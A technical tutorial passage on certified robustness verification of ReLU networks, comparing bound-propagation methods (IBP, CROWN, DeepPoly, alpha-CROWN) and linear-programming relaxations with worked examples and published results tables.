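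DeepZ uses the same parallelograms but moves forward from the input. In the example it writes r1 as (x1 + x2)/2 + e/2 + (e/2)t1, r2 as (x1 - x2)/2 + e/2 + (e/2)t2 and r3 as x1/2 + e/4 + (e/4)t3, with each t free between -1 and 1. Inserting these into the margin gives

m = 1 - 0.875e - 0.75x1 + 0.125e t3 - 0.5e t1 - 0.5e t2.

The smallest value is 1 - 2.75e, the same as Fast-Lin's.

CROWN and DeepPoly both use the backward pass and choose the lower slope by the area rule. In the example network, every interval is a tie under this rule. The two methods break ties differently, so CROWN certifies 0.4 and DeepPoly certifies 0.333.

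Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the linear program built from Ehlers's triangles. Every minimization linear program has a dual, a maximization problem in which any allowed point gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Here the dual has the form of a network running backwards. It starts from the negated margin coefficients, multiplies by the transposed weights, and at each unstable ReLU scales positive values by λ and negative values by a number α anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the starting vector is negated, positive values here correspond to negative coefficients in the backward pass above, so the rule is the same and the free dual variable α is the lower slope.

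The dual method could search for the best α, but it fixes α at λ, which makes the backward network linear. Weng and colleagues point out that it then computes layer bounds by the same procedure as Fast-Lin, though the two are derived very differently. The dual method therefore also gives 1 - 2.75e on the example network.

Wong and Kolter wanted a bound that was fast enough to compute and smooth enough to train on. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to minimize the worst loss their bound allowed at epsilon = 0.1. At most 5.82% of the test images could then be misclassified under any attack of that size, and a PGD attack succeeded on 4.11%. When the same architecture was trained normally, the bound certified none of the test images, and PGD succeeded on 81.68%. Training with the bound took two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training, because the interval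 calculation sends one vector through the network for every input dimension and another for every unstable neuron.

Their bound is differentiable in epsilon, so they could also find the certified radius with Newton's method, which uses the bound's slope to choose the next epsilon to try. This took five or six steps per image.

### The best slope depends on the objective

Slope 1 gives the largest radius for the margin of the example network, but it gives the worst lower bound on r3 alone. The verifier needs that bound to compute an interval for a neuron in the next layer that receives r3. The lower line gives r3 ≥ αx1, whose minimum is -αe, so slope 1 gives -e and slope 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. IBP also gives 0, because it applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

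| Method | Slope for r3 | Bound on the margin | Certified radius | Lower bound on r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | none | 1 - 4e | 0.250 | 0 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 1 - 3e | 0.333 | 0 |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Wong and Kolter | 1/2 | 1 - 2.75e | 0.364 | -e/2 |
| CROWN | 1 | 1 - 2.5e | 0.400 | -e |
| Best slope for each objective | 1, then 0 | 1 - 2.5e | 0.400 | 0 |
| Exact value | | 1 - 1.5e | 0.667 | 0 |

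CROWN is not always tighter than IBP, although it takes far more computation. Tang's algorithm keeps the overlap of the two methods' intervals, so its bounds are never looser than IBP's. This adds little computation to CROWN because the IBP interval is quick to compute.

CROWN is not always tighter than Fast-Lin either. One counterexample adds a neuron ReLU(x1 + 1), which is always on when e is below 1 and so equals x1 + 1, and uses the objective r3 - ReLU(x1 + 1)/2 + 1/2. This simplifies to r3 - x1/2, which is half the absolute value of x1 and has a minimum of 0. Replacing r3 with its lower line αx1 gives (α - 1/2)x1. Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum, while CROWN's slope, whether 0 or 1, gives -e/2. The gains over Fast-Lin that Zhang and colleagues measured are averages, so they are consistent with cases like this one.

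The area rule sets α_i from the interval alone, but the best choice also depends on the worst input, meaning the one that minimizes the linear bound. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the bound with respect to α_i is the coefficient a_i times the value of z_i at the worst input. Since lower slopes matter only where a_i is positive, α_i should rise if z_i is positive at that input and fall if z_i is negative. In the example, the worst input for the margin has x1 = e, where the derivative is e/2, and the worst input for r3 alone has x1 = -e, where the derivative is -e.

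### Tuning the slopes by gradient ascent

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treated the lower slopes as variables and chose them with a gradient method. They called the result an optimized bound, but it is now usually known as alpha-CROWN.

1. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and compute the bound on the margin.
2. Compute the derivative of that bound with respect to every slope, using the same automatic differentiation that serves for training.
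3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and set any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

On the example network, starting from α = 1/2, the derivative e/2 pushes the slope up until it reaches 1, and the bound rises from 1 - 2.75e to 1 - 2.5e. With r3 as the objective, the same procedure pushes the slope down to 0. (Xu and colleagues print the search for the lower bound as a minimum over the slopes. It has to be a maximum, as in the example.)

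Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so every round of the search produces a valid bound, even before the search converges. The verifier can therefore stop when the bound turns positive or time runs out. A poor step size wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate.

If the intervals stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as exactly solving the linear program with the triangles. Xu and colleagues infer this from Salman and colleagues' result that the slopes are equivalent to the variables of Wong and Kolter's dual problem. Gradient ascent may not reach the best slopes, because in deeper networks the slopes of different layers multiply each other and it can converge to a worse combination.

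### Tuning the intervals along with the slopes

The intervals of the later layers also come from backward passes, so they depend on slopes. Xu and colleagues backpropagate the gradient of the final bound through these intervals. A slope can then improve the bound on the margin directly, in the pass that computes it, and indirectly, by narrowing a later neuron's interval and so shrinking the shape that replaces that neuron. A linear program cannot do this, because treating l and u as unknowns would make its constraints nonlinear, with products and quotients of unknowns.

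A small extension of the example network shows how this can beat the linear program. Let e = 0.3 and add a second hidden layer with two neurons,

- r4 = ReLU(r3 + 0.1)
- r5 = ReLU(r3 + 1)

and let the margin be r5 - r4 - 0.85. Because r3 is never negative, both new neurons are always on, and the margin is 0.05 for every input.

CROWN uses a lower line of slope 1 for r3, which gives r3 ≥ -0.3. The input z to r4 then lies in [-0.2, 0.4], so CROWN treats r4 as unstable and uses the upper line (2/3)(z + 0.2). Passing the bound back gives r3/3 - 0.05, which is at least -0.15 when r3 ≥ -0.3. A linear program with the same intervals uses r3 ≥ 0 and gets a bound of -0.05, which still doesn't certify robustness.

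Now treat the slope α used for r4's interval as a variable, and use slope 0 for r3 in the pass that bounds the margin. The lower end of the interval is 0.1 - 0.3α. For α between 1/3 and 1 the bound on the margin is

0.15 - 0.4α/(1 + α),

which rises as α falls. At α = 1 it is -0.05, the linear program's value. At α = 1/3 the interval's lower end reaches 0, r4 becomes stable, and the bound is 0.05, the exact margin. The linear program could also have certified this network if it had received better intervals, for instance IBP's. Joint tuning improves whichever intervals matter to the objective without having to know in advance which ones they are.

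The example can use one slope for r3 when bounding r4 and another when bounding the margin because each bound is a separate proof. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines alpha-CROWN with a separate maximization over the slopes for each objective. In a large network, storing a separate set of slopes for bounding each neuron in every layer takes much more memory than storing one shared set.

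Xu and colleagues plot the same effect on a real network. A linear program built on intervals from untuned slopes is much tighter than the untuned bound, but within 200 gradient steps the tuned bound becomes tighter than that linear program. A new linear program built on the tuned intervals is only slightly tighter than the tuned bound. The gain over the first linear program therefore comes from the intervals, and solving the final relaxation exactly adds little.

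### What tuning gains in running time

Xu and colleagues measured the benefit inside a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. This method splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case until all are proved or an adversarial example is found. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases. The tests used three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, one GPU, and a limit of one hour per query. The verifier took 100 gradient steps for the first bound and 10 for each later case. For the smallest network, Base, the queries were sorted by how long an earlier verifier based on linear programs had taken. The table gives average seconds per query, with that earlier verifier in the second column.

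| Queries | Linear programs | Untuned slopes, many cases at once | Tuned slopes, one case at a time | Tuned slopes, many cases at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

With untuned slopes, the verifier was slightly slower than the one that solved linear programs, although the GPU could bound hundreds of cases at once. Tuning the slopes made the same parallel verifier 5 to 50 times faster. The factor of 5, for the hard queries, is probably too low, because a query that reaches the one-hour limit is counted as taking one hour even if it would have taken longer. The linear-program verifier ran out of time on 35% of the hard queries and on about half of those for the two larger networks.

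These figures are weak evidence of how much tuning enlarges a certified radius without branching. They also reflect differences in both hardware and method, since the linear programs ran on a CPU core and the tuned bounds on a GPU. Xu and colleagues also ran their verifier on a single core, and it still did much better than the linear-program baseline.

### Alpha-CROWN in 2026

Alpha-CROWN now serves mainly as the first stage of a larger verifier, alpha,beta-CROWN. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), that verifier first computes a bound with tuned slopes and uses branch and bound only if the bound is not tight enough. During branching, it tunes the slopes together with extra variables, introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), that account for the ReLUs fixed on or off in each case.

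Users now trade the number of gradient steps against the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies verification to networks that encode data for transmission over noisy channels, starts from IBP intervals and then takes T gradient steps, each of which requires a full backward pass. With T = 0 and slopes of 0 or 1, its algorithm reduces to DeepPoly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes using many cases instead, by splitting the input region into small boxes and bounding tens of thousands of them at once on a GPU. Few ReLUs remain unstable on a tiny box, so even a coarse bound can be enough. This works best with few inputs, because the number of boxes grows quickly with the input dimension.

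Tuning the slopes cannot remove all the looseness, however many gradient steps are taken. Chiu and colleagues show that if the verifier has only the interval of each pre-activation, the linear bound with the best slopes has the same minimum over the box of intervals as the ReLUs themselves. The remaining looseness comes from requiring the lines to hold over that whole box, including combinations of values that no input produces. In the example network, the upper lines of r1 and r2 must allow for both pre-activations being 2e at once, which would need x1 = 2e. Chiu and colleagues note that bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons but usually becomes less effective as the radius grows, even when combined with branching.

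## Solving the linear program exactly and measuring how tight it is

A linear-programming solver, unlike the backward pass, can use all three sides of every triangle at once, so it returns the best bound that triangles over the given intervals can provide. Comparing that bound with the true minimum shows how much looseness comes from the triangles rather than from the shortcuts of faster methods.

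### The program

The variables are the input x and, for each hidden layer k, the vector z_k that enters its ReLUs and the vector y_k that leaves them, with y_0 = x. The program minimizes the margin a·y_K + d under these constraints:

- each input coordinate lies within ε of its original value
- z_k = W_k y_(k-1) + b_k for every hidden layer
- y = z for every neuron that is always on, and y = 0 for every neuron that is always off
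- y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l) for every unstable neuron

Each unstable neuron adds three inequalities, which define a triangle and already keep z between l and u. If the input set were a Euclidean ball, its constraint would be nonlinear, so the problem would still be convex but no longer a linear program.

In the example network, the lowest margin requires r1 and r2 to be as large as possible and r3 to be as small as possible. The upper lines allow r1 + r2 = x1 + 2e, and the triangle's two lower sides allow r3 = max(0, x1). The margin is then

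1 - 2e - x1 + max(0, x1)/2,

which falls as x1 grows and reaches 1 - 2.5e at x1 = e. This is the bound that the best lower slope gave, so the solver also certifies a radius of 0.4. As before, the two upper lines account for the entire remaining error of e.

### Why the dual cannot do better

We can also prove the bound by adding up constraints, each with a nonnegative weight. We give both upper lines weight 1, and the constraints r3 ≥ x1 and x1 ≤ e weight 1/2 each. The sum is m ≥ 1 - 2.5e. Solving the dual program finds the weights that give the highest bound.

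The weights on r3's constraints also show why the lower slope α is a dual variable. The margin contains r3/2, so the weights on the triangle's two lower sides, r3 ≥ x1 and r3 ≥ 0, must add up to 1/2. If r3 ≥ x1 has weight s, the weighted constraints add up to r3/2 ≥ s·x1, which is the lower line with slope α = 2s. Choosing α is therefore the same as choosing how to divide the weight between the two sides.

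If a linear program has a finite minimum, the best weights reach it exactly, a textbook result called strong duality. Salman and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that strong duality also holds for relaxations of curved activation functions such as tanh, if the bounding curves have limited slopes. The usual proof requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and a relaxed network may not have one. In their example, a neuron's input z is always -1, but its proven interval is [-1, 1]. The triangle has no height at z = -1, so the only allowed point lies on its boundary.

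The dual of the relaxed problem is therefore exactly as tight as the relaxation. In 2018, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed a more promising alternative, which takes the dual of the original problem with its exact ReLUs. Theorem 4.2 of Salman and colleagues shows that this dual gives the same bound as the tightest layer-wise relaxation. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved this for ReLU networks.

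The example network shows how a dual can use exact ReLUs and still lose tightness. With z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 - x2 and z3 = x1, the margin for every input equals

m = 1 + (z1/2 - ReLU(z1)) + (z2/2 - ReLU(z2)) + (ReLU(z3) - z3)/2 - x1/2,

because the terms without a ReLU add up to zero. The dual bounds this sum by minimizing each part separately over its own interval. The two brackets with z1 and z2 can each fall to -e, the part with z3 never falls below 0, and -x1/2 can fall to -e/2. The total is again 1 - 2.5e. Each of the brackets reaches -e only when its z is at an end of [-2e, 2e], but whenever z1 is at an end, z2 is 0. Minimizing part by part ignores that connection.

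The factors of 1/2 in this formula are the dual's multipliers, and the theorem implies that no other choice gives a better bound. Each part is a linear function of a neuron's input z and output y, so it has the same minimum over the ReLU's graph as over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle. The dual therefore gives the same bound for the ReLU as for its triangle.

The dual still has a practical advantage, because a verifier can stop optimizing it at any time and keep a valid lower bound. Stopping early on the original program doesn't guarantee one, because a feasible point that isn't optimal has a value above the minimum.

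### What the framework covers

Salman and colleagues used these results to put earlier verifiers into one framework, which covers every method that replaces an activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over a box of pre-activation intervals. For ReLU networks, these are the single-neuron relaxations. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's dual method all solve the resulting program approximately, using one upper and one lower line per neuron. The framework also includes IBP, which is looser.

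The bound from the tightest relaxation therefore limits the whole family, and Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published their paper, saw no significant new method in it but thought it did "a nice job" of relating the known verifiers.

The framework excludes methods that use more than one neuron's interval at a time, such as semidefinite relaxations and linear constraints that combine a ReLU with the weighted sum feeding it. It also excludes exact solvers, branch and bound, bounds on how fast a network's output can change, and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and certifies the result with high probability.

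### Three ways to use the solver

The intervals are inputs to the linear program, so the final bound depends on how the verifier computed them. Salman and colleagues compared three algorithms that differ in how much they use a linear-programming solver. LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's method and uses no solver. LP-LAST computes the hidden intervals the same way but solves the final program for the margin exactly. LP-ALL also solves the final program exactly, but it computes each hidden neuron's interval by solving two linear programs, one for each end.

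LP-LAST and LP-ALL agree on the example network, because all its ReLUs are in the first hidden layer, where the intervals are exact. They differ on the extended network from the previous section, with e = 0.3, r4 = ReLU(r3 + 0.1), r5 = ReLU(r3 + 1) and margin r5 - r4 - 0.85. The true margin there is always 0.05.

| Algorithm | Hidden intervals | Margin | Bound on the example network | Bound on the extended network |
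|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-GREEDY | backward pass | backward pass | 1 - 2.75e | 0 |
| LP-LAST | backward pass | linear program | 1 - 2.5e | 0.017 |
| LP-ALL | linear programs | linear program | 1 - 2.5e | 0.05 |
| Exact value | | | 1 - 1.5e | 0.05 |

In the extended network, LP-GREEDY uses slope 1/2 for r3 and gets r3 ≥ -0.15. The input to r4 then lies in [-0.05, 0.4], so r4 is treated as unstable. Replacing r4 with its upper line gives a lower bound of r3/9 + 1/60 on the margin. With r3 ≥ -0.15, this bound is 0, which does not certify robustness. LP-LAST keeps the same interval for the input to r4, but its final program includes the constraint r3 ≥ 0, which raises the bound to 1/60. LP-ALL also uses r3 ≥ 0 when it bounds the input to r4. This narrows the interval to [0.1, 0.4], so r4 is stable and the bound is exact.

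### Why LP-ALL is the ceiling

No single-neuron method that bounds each layer from the layers before it can be tighter than LP-ALL. We can prove this layer by layer.

1. LP-ALL's intervals in the first hidden layer are exact, so every other method's sound intervals contain them.
2. If one interval contains another, the triangle over the larger interval contains the triangle over the smaller one. The corners of the smaller triangle lie on the ReLU's graph, and the larger triangle contains that part of the graph. Every other valid single-neuron shape over the larger interval contains the larger triangle.
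3. LP-ALL therefore minimizes over a smaller set than the other method does, so its intervals in the next layer are at least as tight. The argument repeats through all the layers until it reaches the margin.

Xu and colleagues found that alpha-CROWN can beat a linear program, but that program kept its hidden intervals fixed, as LP-LAST does. Alpha-CROWN can't beat LP-ALL, because each of its tuned intervals still comes from two-line shapes that contain the triangles, so none can be tighter than LP-ALL's. In the extended network, alpha-CROWN's bound rises past LP-LAST's and stops at 0.05, the same value as LP-ALL's. *Beta-CROWN* uses the name "LP verifier" for programs whose intervals usually come from a method that needs less computation and stay fixed, so a claim to beat the "LP verifier" isn't a claim to beat LP-ALL.

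A verifier whose only relaxation is the triangle can pass the ceiling if it also uses information from later layers. Ehlers did this by adding the condition that a counterexample must have a margin of zero or less. In the example network at e = 0.45, LP-ALL's bound is -0.125, and the triangles allow a margin of zero or less only if x1 is at least 0.2. If we keep only those inputs, r3 is always on, and the intervals of r1 and r2 shrink from [-0.9, 0.9] to [-0.25, 0.9]. A second linear program with the new triangles gives a minimum margin of about 0.13, so no counterexample exists. The network is therefore robust at 0.45, although LP-ALL can certify only radii below 0.4.

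### The cost of computing the ceiling

LP-ALL is too slow for routine use. Salman and colleagues estimated that testing a network of 10,000 neurons on ten images requires about 100,000 linear programs, which would take about 11 days at ten seconds each. That estimate assumes one program per neuron, and computing both ends of every interval would require twice as many.

The programs within a layer don't depend on each other, so the researchers ran them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments involved around 100 million jobs and took more than 22 CPU-years, or roughly seven seconds per job. Each program took longer to solve in wider and deeper networks, and in later layers. Programs for robustly trained networks also took longer than those for ordinary ones, although such training usually makes mixed-integer solvers faster. This is probably because the linear-programming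 code did not simplify stable neurons.

### Robust error on MNIST

The robust error of a network at a given epsilon is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change of at most epsilon. Attacks give a lower bound on it, since each successful attack finds an image that counts as an error, and certificates give an upper bound, since each one proves that an image does not. Salman and colleagues computed both bounds for small fully connected networks on MNIST and also ran the mixed-integer solver (MILP) of Tjeng and colleagues for up to an hour per image.

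The table covers networks trained in three ways. Normal training minimizes the error on ordinary images. Adversarial training uses images that PGD has altered to fool the network. Certified training minimizes Wong and Kolter's bound on the worst loss. For adversarial and certified training, the epsilon in the table is also the one used in training. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, except one marked "1 × 500", which has a single hidden layer of 500. All errors are percentages.

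| Training | Epsilon | Ordinary error | PGD lower bound | MILP lower and upper bounds | LP-ALL upper bound | LP-GREEDY upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
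| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62 | 6.06 | 6.11 to 11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Adversarial, 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 to 30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 (exact) | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 15.72 | 33.85 | 36.33 (exact) | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 (exact) | 60.17 | 66.85 |
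| Certified | 0.4 | 67.97 | 81.85 | 83.17 (exact) | 83.62 | 87.89 |

For the adversarially trained two-layer network at epsilon = 0.1, solving every program exactly reduced the upper bound on robust error from 71.34% (LP-GREEDY) to 61.59% (LP-ALL). The MILP solver proved that the true robust error is at most 34.37%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust and correctly classified, but LP-ALL could not certify them. LP-ALL closed only 18% to 26% of the gap between LP-GREEDY's bound and the true error, depending on where the true error lies between the MILP bounds.

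At smaller epsilons LP-ALL recovered more of the excess. For the normally trained network at epsilon 0.02, it recovered between 35% and 40%, but its upper bound was still about twice the true error. At 0.05, the MILP bounds for this network are too far apart for the result to be good evidence of a barrier. If most of the images MILP left undecided are vulnerable, LP-ALL's bound of 97.95% is nearly exact.

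With certified training, the MILP solver finished on every image, so the true robust error is known. At epsilon = 0.1, LP-ALL's upper bound was within 2.8 percentage points of the true error. At 0.3, it was within 0.32 points, while LP-GREEDY's was 7 points too high, so solving the linear programs exactly removed about 95% of the excess. Salman and colleagues give this result little weight because the network already misclassifies 39% of ordinary images. Still, it shows that the upper bound can be very close to the true error on a network trained for relaxed bounds.

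### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the second experiment, the researchers searched for the certified radius of each algorithm and the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. Most of the networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The researchers used only ten random test images from each dataset because LP-ALL took so much computation. They trained the robust networks at epsilon = 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, on CIFAR-10.

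The table gives mean radii in thousandths for some of the networks. The small convolutional network has two convolutional layers and the deep one has four.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD | PGD radius ÷ LP-ALL radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Normal | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 73.42 | 77.09 | 85.94 | 155.16 | 1.8 |
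| MNIST, small convolutional | Certified | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, deep convolutional | Normal | 6.12 | 6.42 | 8.76 | 43.32 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | Normal | 12.64 | 13.27 | 16.84 | 45.84 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 | Adversarial | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Normal | 7.48 | 7.86 | 8.46 | 20.13 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Adversarial | 24.33 | 26.53 | 27.59 | 37.90 | 1.4 |
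| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Certified | 67.34 | 72.27 | 77.84 | 157.01 | 2.0 |

In their summary, Salman and colleagues report that on MNIST, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for those with certified training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius. These ranges are rounded. Across all their CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's mean radius was 1.4 to 2.4 times LP-ALL's, and on the deep MNIST network, PGD's radius was 7.1 times LP-GREEDY's.

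In the deepest networks, computing the hidden intervals exactly increased the radius more than solving only the final program exactly. For the normally trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, LP-LAST enlarged LP-GREEDY's radius by 5%, while LP-ALL enlarged it by 33%. In the deep convolutional network, the gain from LP-ALL was 43%. The radius search has a tolerance of 5%, so LP-LAST's gain could be a single step of the search, but LP-ALL's gains are much larger than that.

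The coarse search probably put one pair of results in the wrong order. On a CIFAR-10 network with random, untrained weights, the mean radius was 0.00893 for LP-GREEDY and 0.00852 for LP-LAST, although LP-LAST uses the same intervals and cannot be looser. The difference is slightly less than the search's tolerance. PGD's radius was also about 1.9 to 4.5 times LP-ALL's on the untrained networks, so training is not the only source of the looseness.

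Certified training shrank the gap on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the ratio of PGD's radius to LP-ALL's was larger after certified training than after adversarial training in all four architectures. This may be because certified training tightened the bound only at the training radius, and the certified networks' LP-ALL radii were 1.5 to 2.8 times that radius. With ten images per network, the difference between the two kinds of training could also be due to chance.

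### How much of the gap the relaxation explains

PGD's own error may account for some of the gap in the radius experiment, but the robust-error results suggest that its share is small, at least in the fully connected networks. In the four certified networks, where the exact error is known, PGD missed 1.1% to 2.6% of the test images. In the adversarially trained network with one hidden layer, it missed at least 2.9%. By comparison, LP-ALL failed to certify at least 27% of images in the two-layer network at the same epsilon.

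Nobody had exact radii for the convolutional networks in these experiments, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the relaxation. The networks were also small by 2019 standards, and the results don't show how the ratio changes in networks with millions of neurons. The theorem that no single-neuron method in the framework can give a tighter bound than LP-ALL holds for networks of any size. The distance between LP-ALL's bound and the true value depends on the network, its training and the radius.

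Researchers soon began looking for ways past the limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced inequalities tighter than the triangle relaxation and reported a fast verifier that did better than any method subject to the barrier could.

The hidden intervals made the largest difference between LP-LAST and LP-ALL in the deepest networks, but tightening them takes computation. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) devotes optimization time to making them as tight as possible, because each ReLU proved stable removes one binary variable from the mixed-integer program. The same effort can be wasteful in branch and bound, where a verifier may bound thousands of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports that the computation needed to update all the hidden intervals there far outweighs the benefit of the tighter relaxations,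 and proposes a way to refine them with less computation.

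## Why the best single-neuron bound stays loose, and when it does not

On the example network, the linear program gives a bound of 1 - 2.5e, while the true smallest margin is 1 - 1.5e. The solver reaches its minimum at false points, which satisfy every constraint although no input produces them. One has x1 = e and x2 = 0. Both r1 and r2 receive e at this input, so the network computes r1 = r2 = e, but the solver sets both to 1.5e, the height of the upper line z/2 + e at z = e.

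Each of these values is possible on its own. The input (e, e/2) gives r1 = 1.5e, and (e, -e/2) gives r2 = 1.5e. For both to happen at once, x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 would each have to be 1.5e. Then x1 would also be 1.5e, which is outside the square.

The triangle for r1 contains the point with z = e and output 1.5e because a convex set contains every mixture of its points, and this one is three quarters of one end of the ReLU's graph, (2e, 2e), and one quarter of the other, (-2e, 0). Only the corners (e, e) and (-e, -e) of the square produce those ends, and mixing the corners in the same proportions gives the input (e/2, e/2), not (e, 0). The triangle still allows an output of 1.5e at (e, 0) because it constrains r1 only through x1 + x2, which equals e at both inputs.

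The program attains its minimum at every point on the edge x1 = e. At (e, e), r1 has its true value of 2e, but r2 is e instead of 0. Moving along the edge shifts the error from one neuron to the other, but the total error stays e.

### Where the error comes from

Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness in single-neuron relaxations, one of which is the lost correlation between pre-activations that creates the false points above. The program ties all neurons to the same input, which is why its bound is tighter than IBP's 1 - 4e. But it builds each triangle from only that neuron's interval, as though the pre-activations could take any combination of values within their intervals.

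Errors also compound from layer to layer. Take e = 0.3 and add back the second-layer neuron q = ReLU(r1 + r2 - 0.6), which is always off. At the false points r1 + r2 is 0.9, so the program allows q to output 0.3. If the margin becomes m - 2q, its true minimum is still 0.55, but the bound falls from 0.25 to -0.35, which triples the error from 0.3 to 0.9. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that when a verifier relaxes one layer at a time, the constraints for later layers never remove a false point from an earlier one, even if the verifier relaxes all the neurons of a layer jointly.

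The third source is the number of unstable neurons, since each one can add error and stable neurons add none. The same network can therefore be easy to certify at one input and hard at another. If the ball in the example network is centred at (0.4, 0) instead, where the margin is 0.4, the inputs to r1 and r2 lie in [0.4 - 2e, 0.4 + 2e], so up to e = 0.2 every ReLU is stable and the bound is exact. For larger e, the bound is 0.6 - 2.5e, while the true minimum is 0.4 - 1.5e. The linear program's certified radius is 0.24, which is 90% of the robust radius of 0.267, compared with 60% at the origin.

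### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues instead divide the looseness of bound propagation into geometric and functional loss. Geometric loss occurs when a verifier replaces the true set of a layer's pre-activations with a larger set that has a simpler shape. Functional loss comes from linear bounds that are lower than they need to be over that larger set.

In the example network, the possible pairs (x1 + x2, x1 - x2) form a diamond with corners at distance 2e from the origin. The intervals replace this diamond with the square around it, which has twice the area. The upper lines must hold over the whole square, so they give r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 2e. If they had to hold only on the diamond, they could be lower with the same slopes, giving r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + e. The bound on the margin would then be exactly 1 - 1.5e, so the linear program's whole error on this network is geometric. Fast-Lin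 has functional loss as well, because its lower line for r3, x1/2, falls to -e/2 on the interval [-e, e], although a ReLU is never negative.

According to Chiu and colleagues, alpha-CROWN has no functional loss, since its best slopes match the ReLUs' minimum over the box of intervals. But the best slope over the box may not give the best certificate. In the example, slope 0 for r3 matches the ReLUs' minimum over the box, 1 - 4e, but certifies only 0.333. Slope 1 gives a lower bound over the box, 1 - 4.5e, but certifies 0.4. The certificate depends on the inputs in the ball, and the worst of them, at x1 = e, is far from the point of the box that slope 0 suits.

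For Euclidean perturbations, geometric loss can grow with the size of the layer. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times for 100 neurons. SDP-CROWN, a verifier for such perturbations, cuts the box down with an ellipsoid but keeps the slopes that alpha-CROWN uses for the box. Chiu and colleagues show a case where the upper line can't move lower with its old slope, even though the set is smaller. A verifier can therefore reduce geometric loss and gain nothing until it also adjusts the slopes.

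### What a different network could achieve

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds. For example, suppose a function is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. We can write it as 1 - ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) or as ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)). For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives the range [-1, 2] for the first form and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second.

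Baader, Mirman and Vechev used this function in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) to explain why the classical approximation theorems are not enough for certification. Those theorems guarantee that some network comes close to any given continuous function, but not that a fast verifier can bound the network well. The paper proves that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance above zero, some finite ReLU network has IBP bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box of inputs. The proof constructs the network but leaves open how large it must be and how hard such a network is to find by training.

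Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show that for every network that classifies three points, there is a true claim about those points that IBP can't prove. This doesn't contradict the approximation theorem, because the unprovable claim may be different for each network. They prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, they give a set of points at distance 2 from each other, and no such network can classify all of them in a way that IBP proves robust at radius α. The number of points in the set grows at most in proportion to 1/α.

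### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

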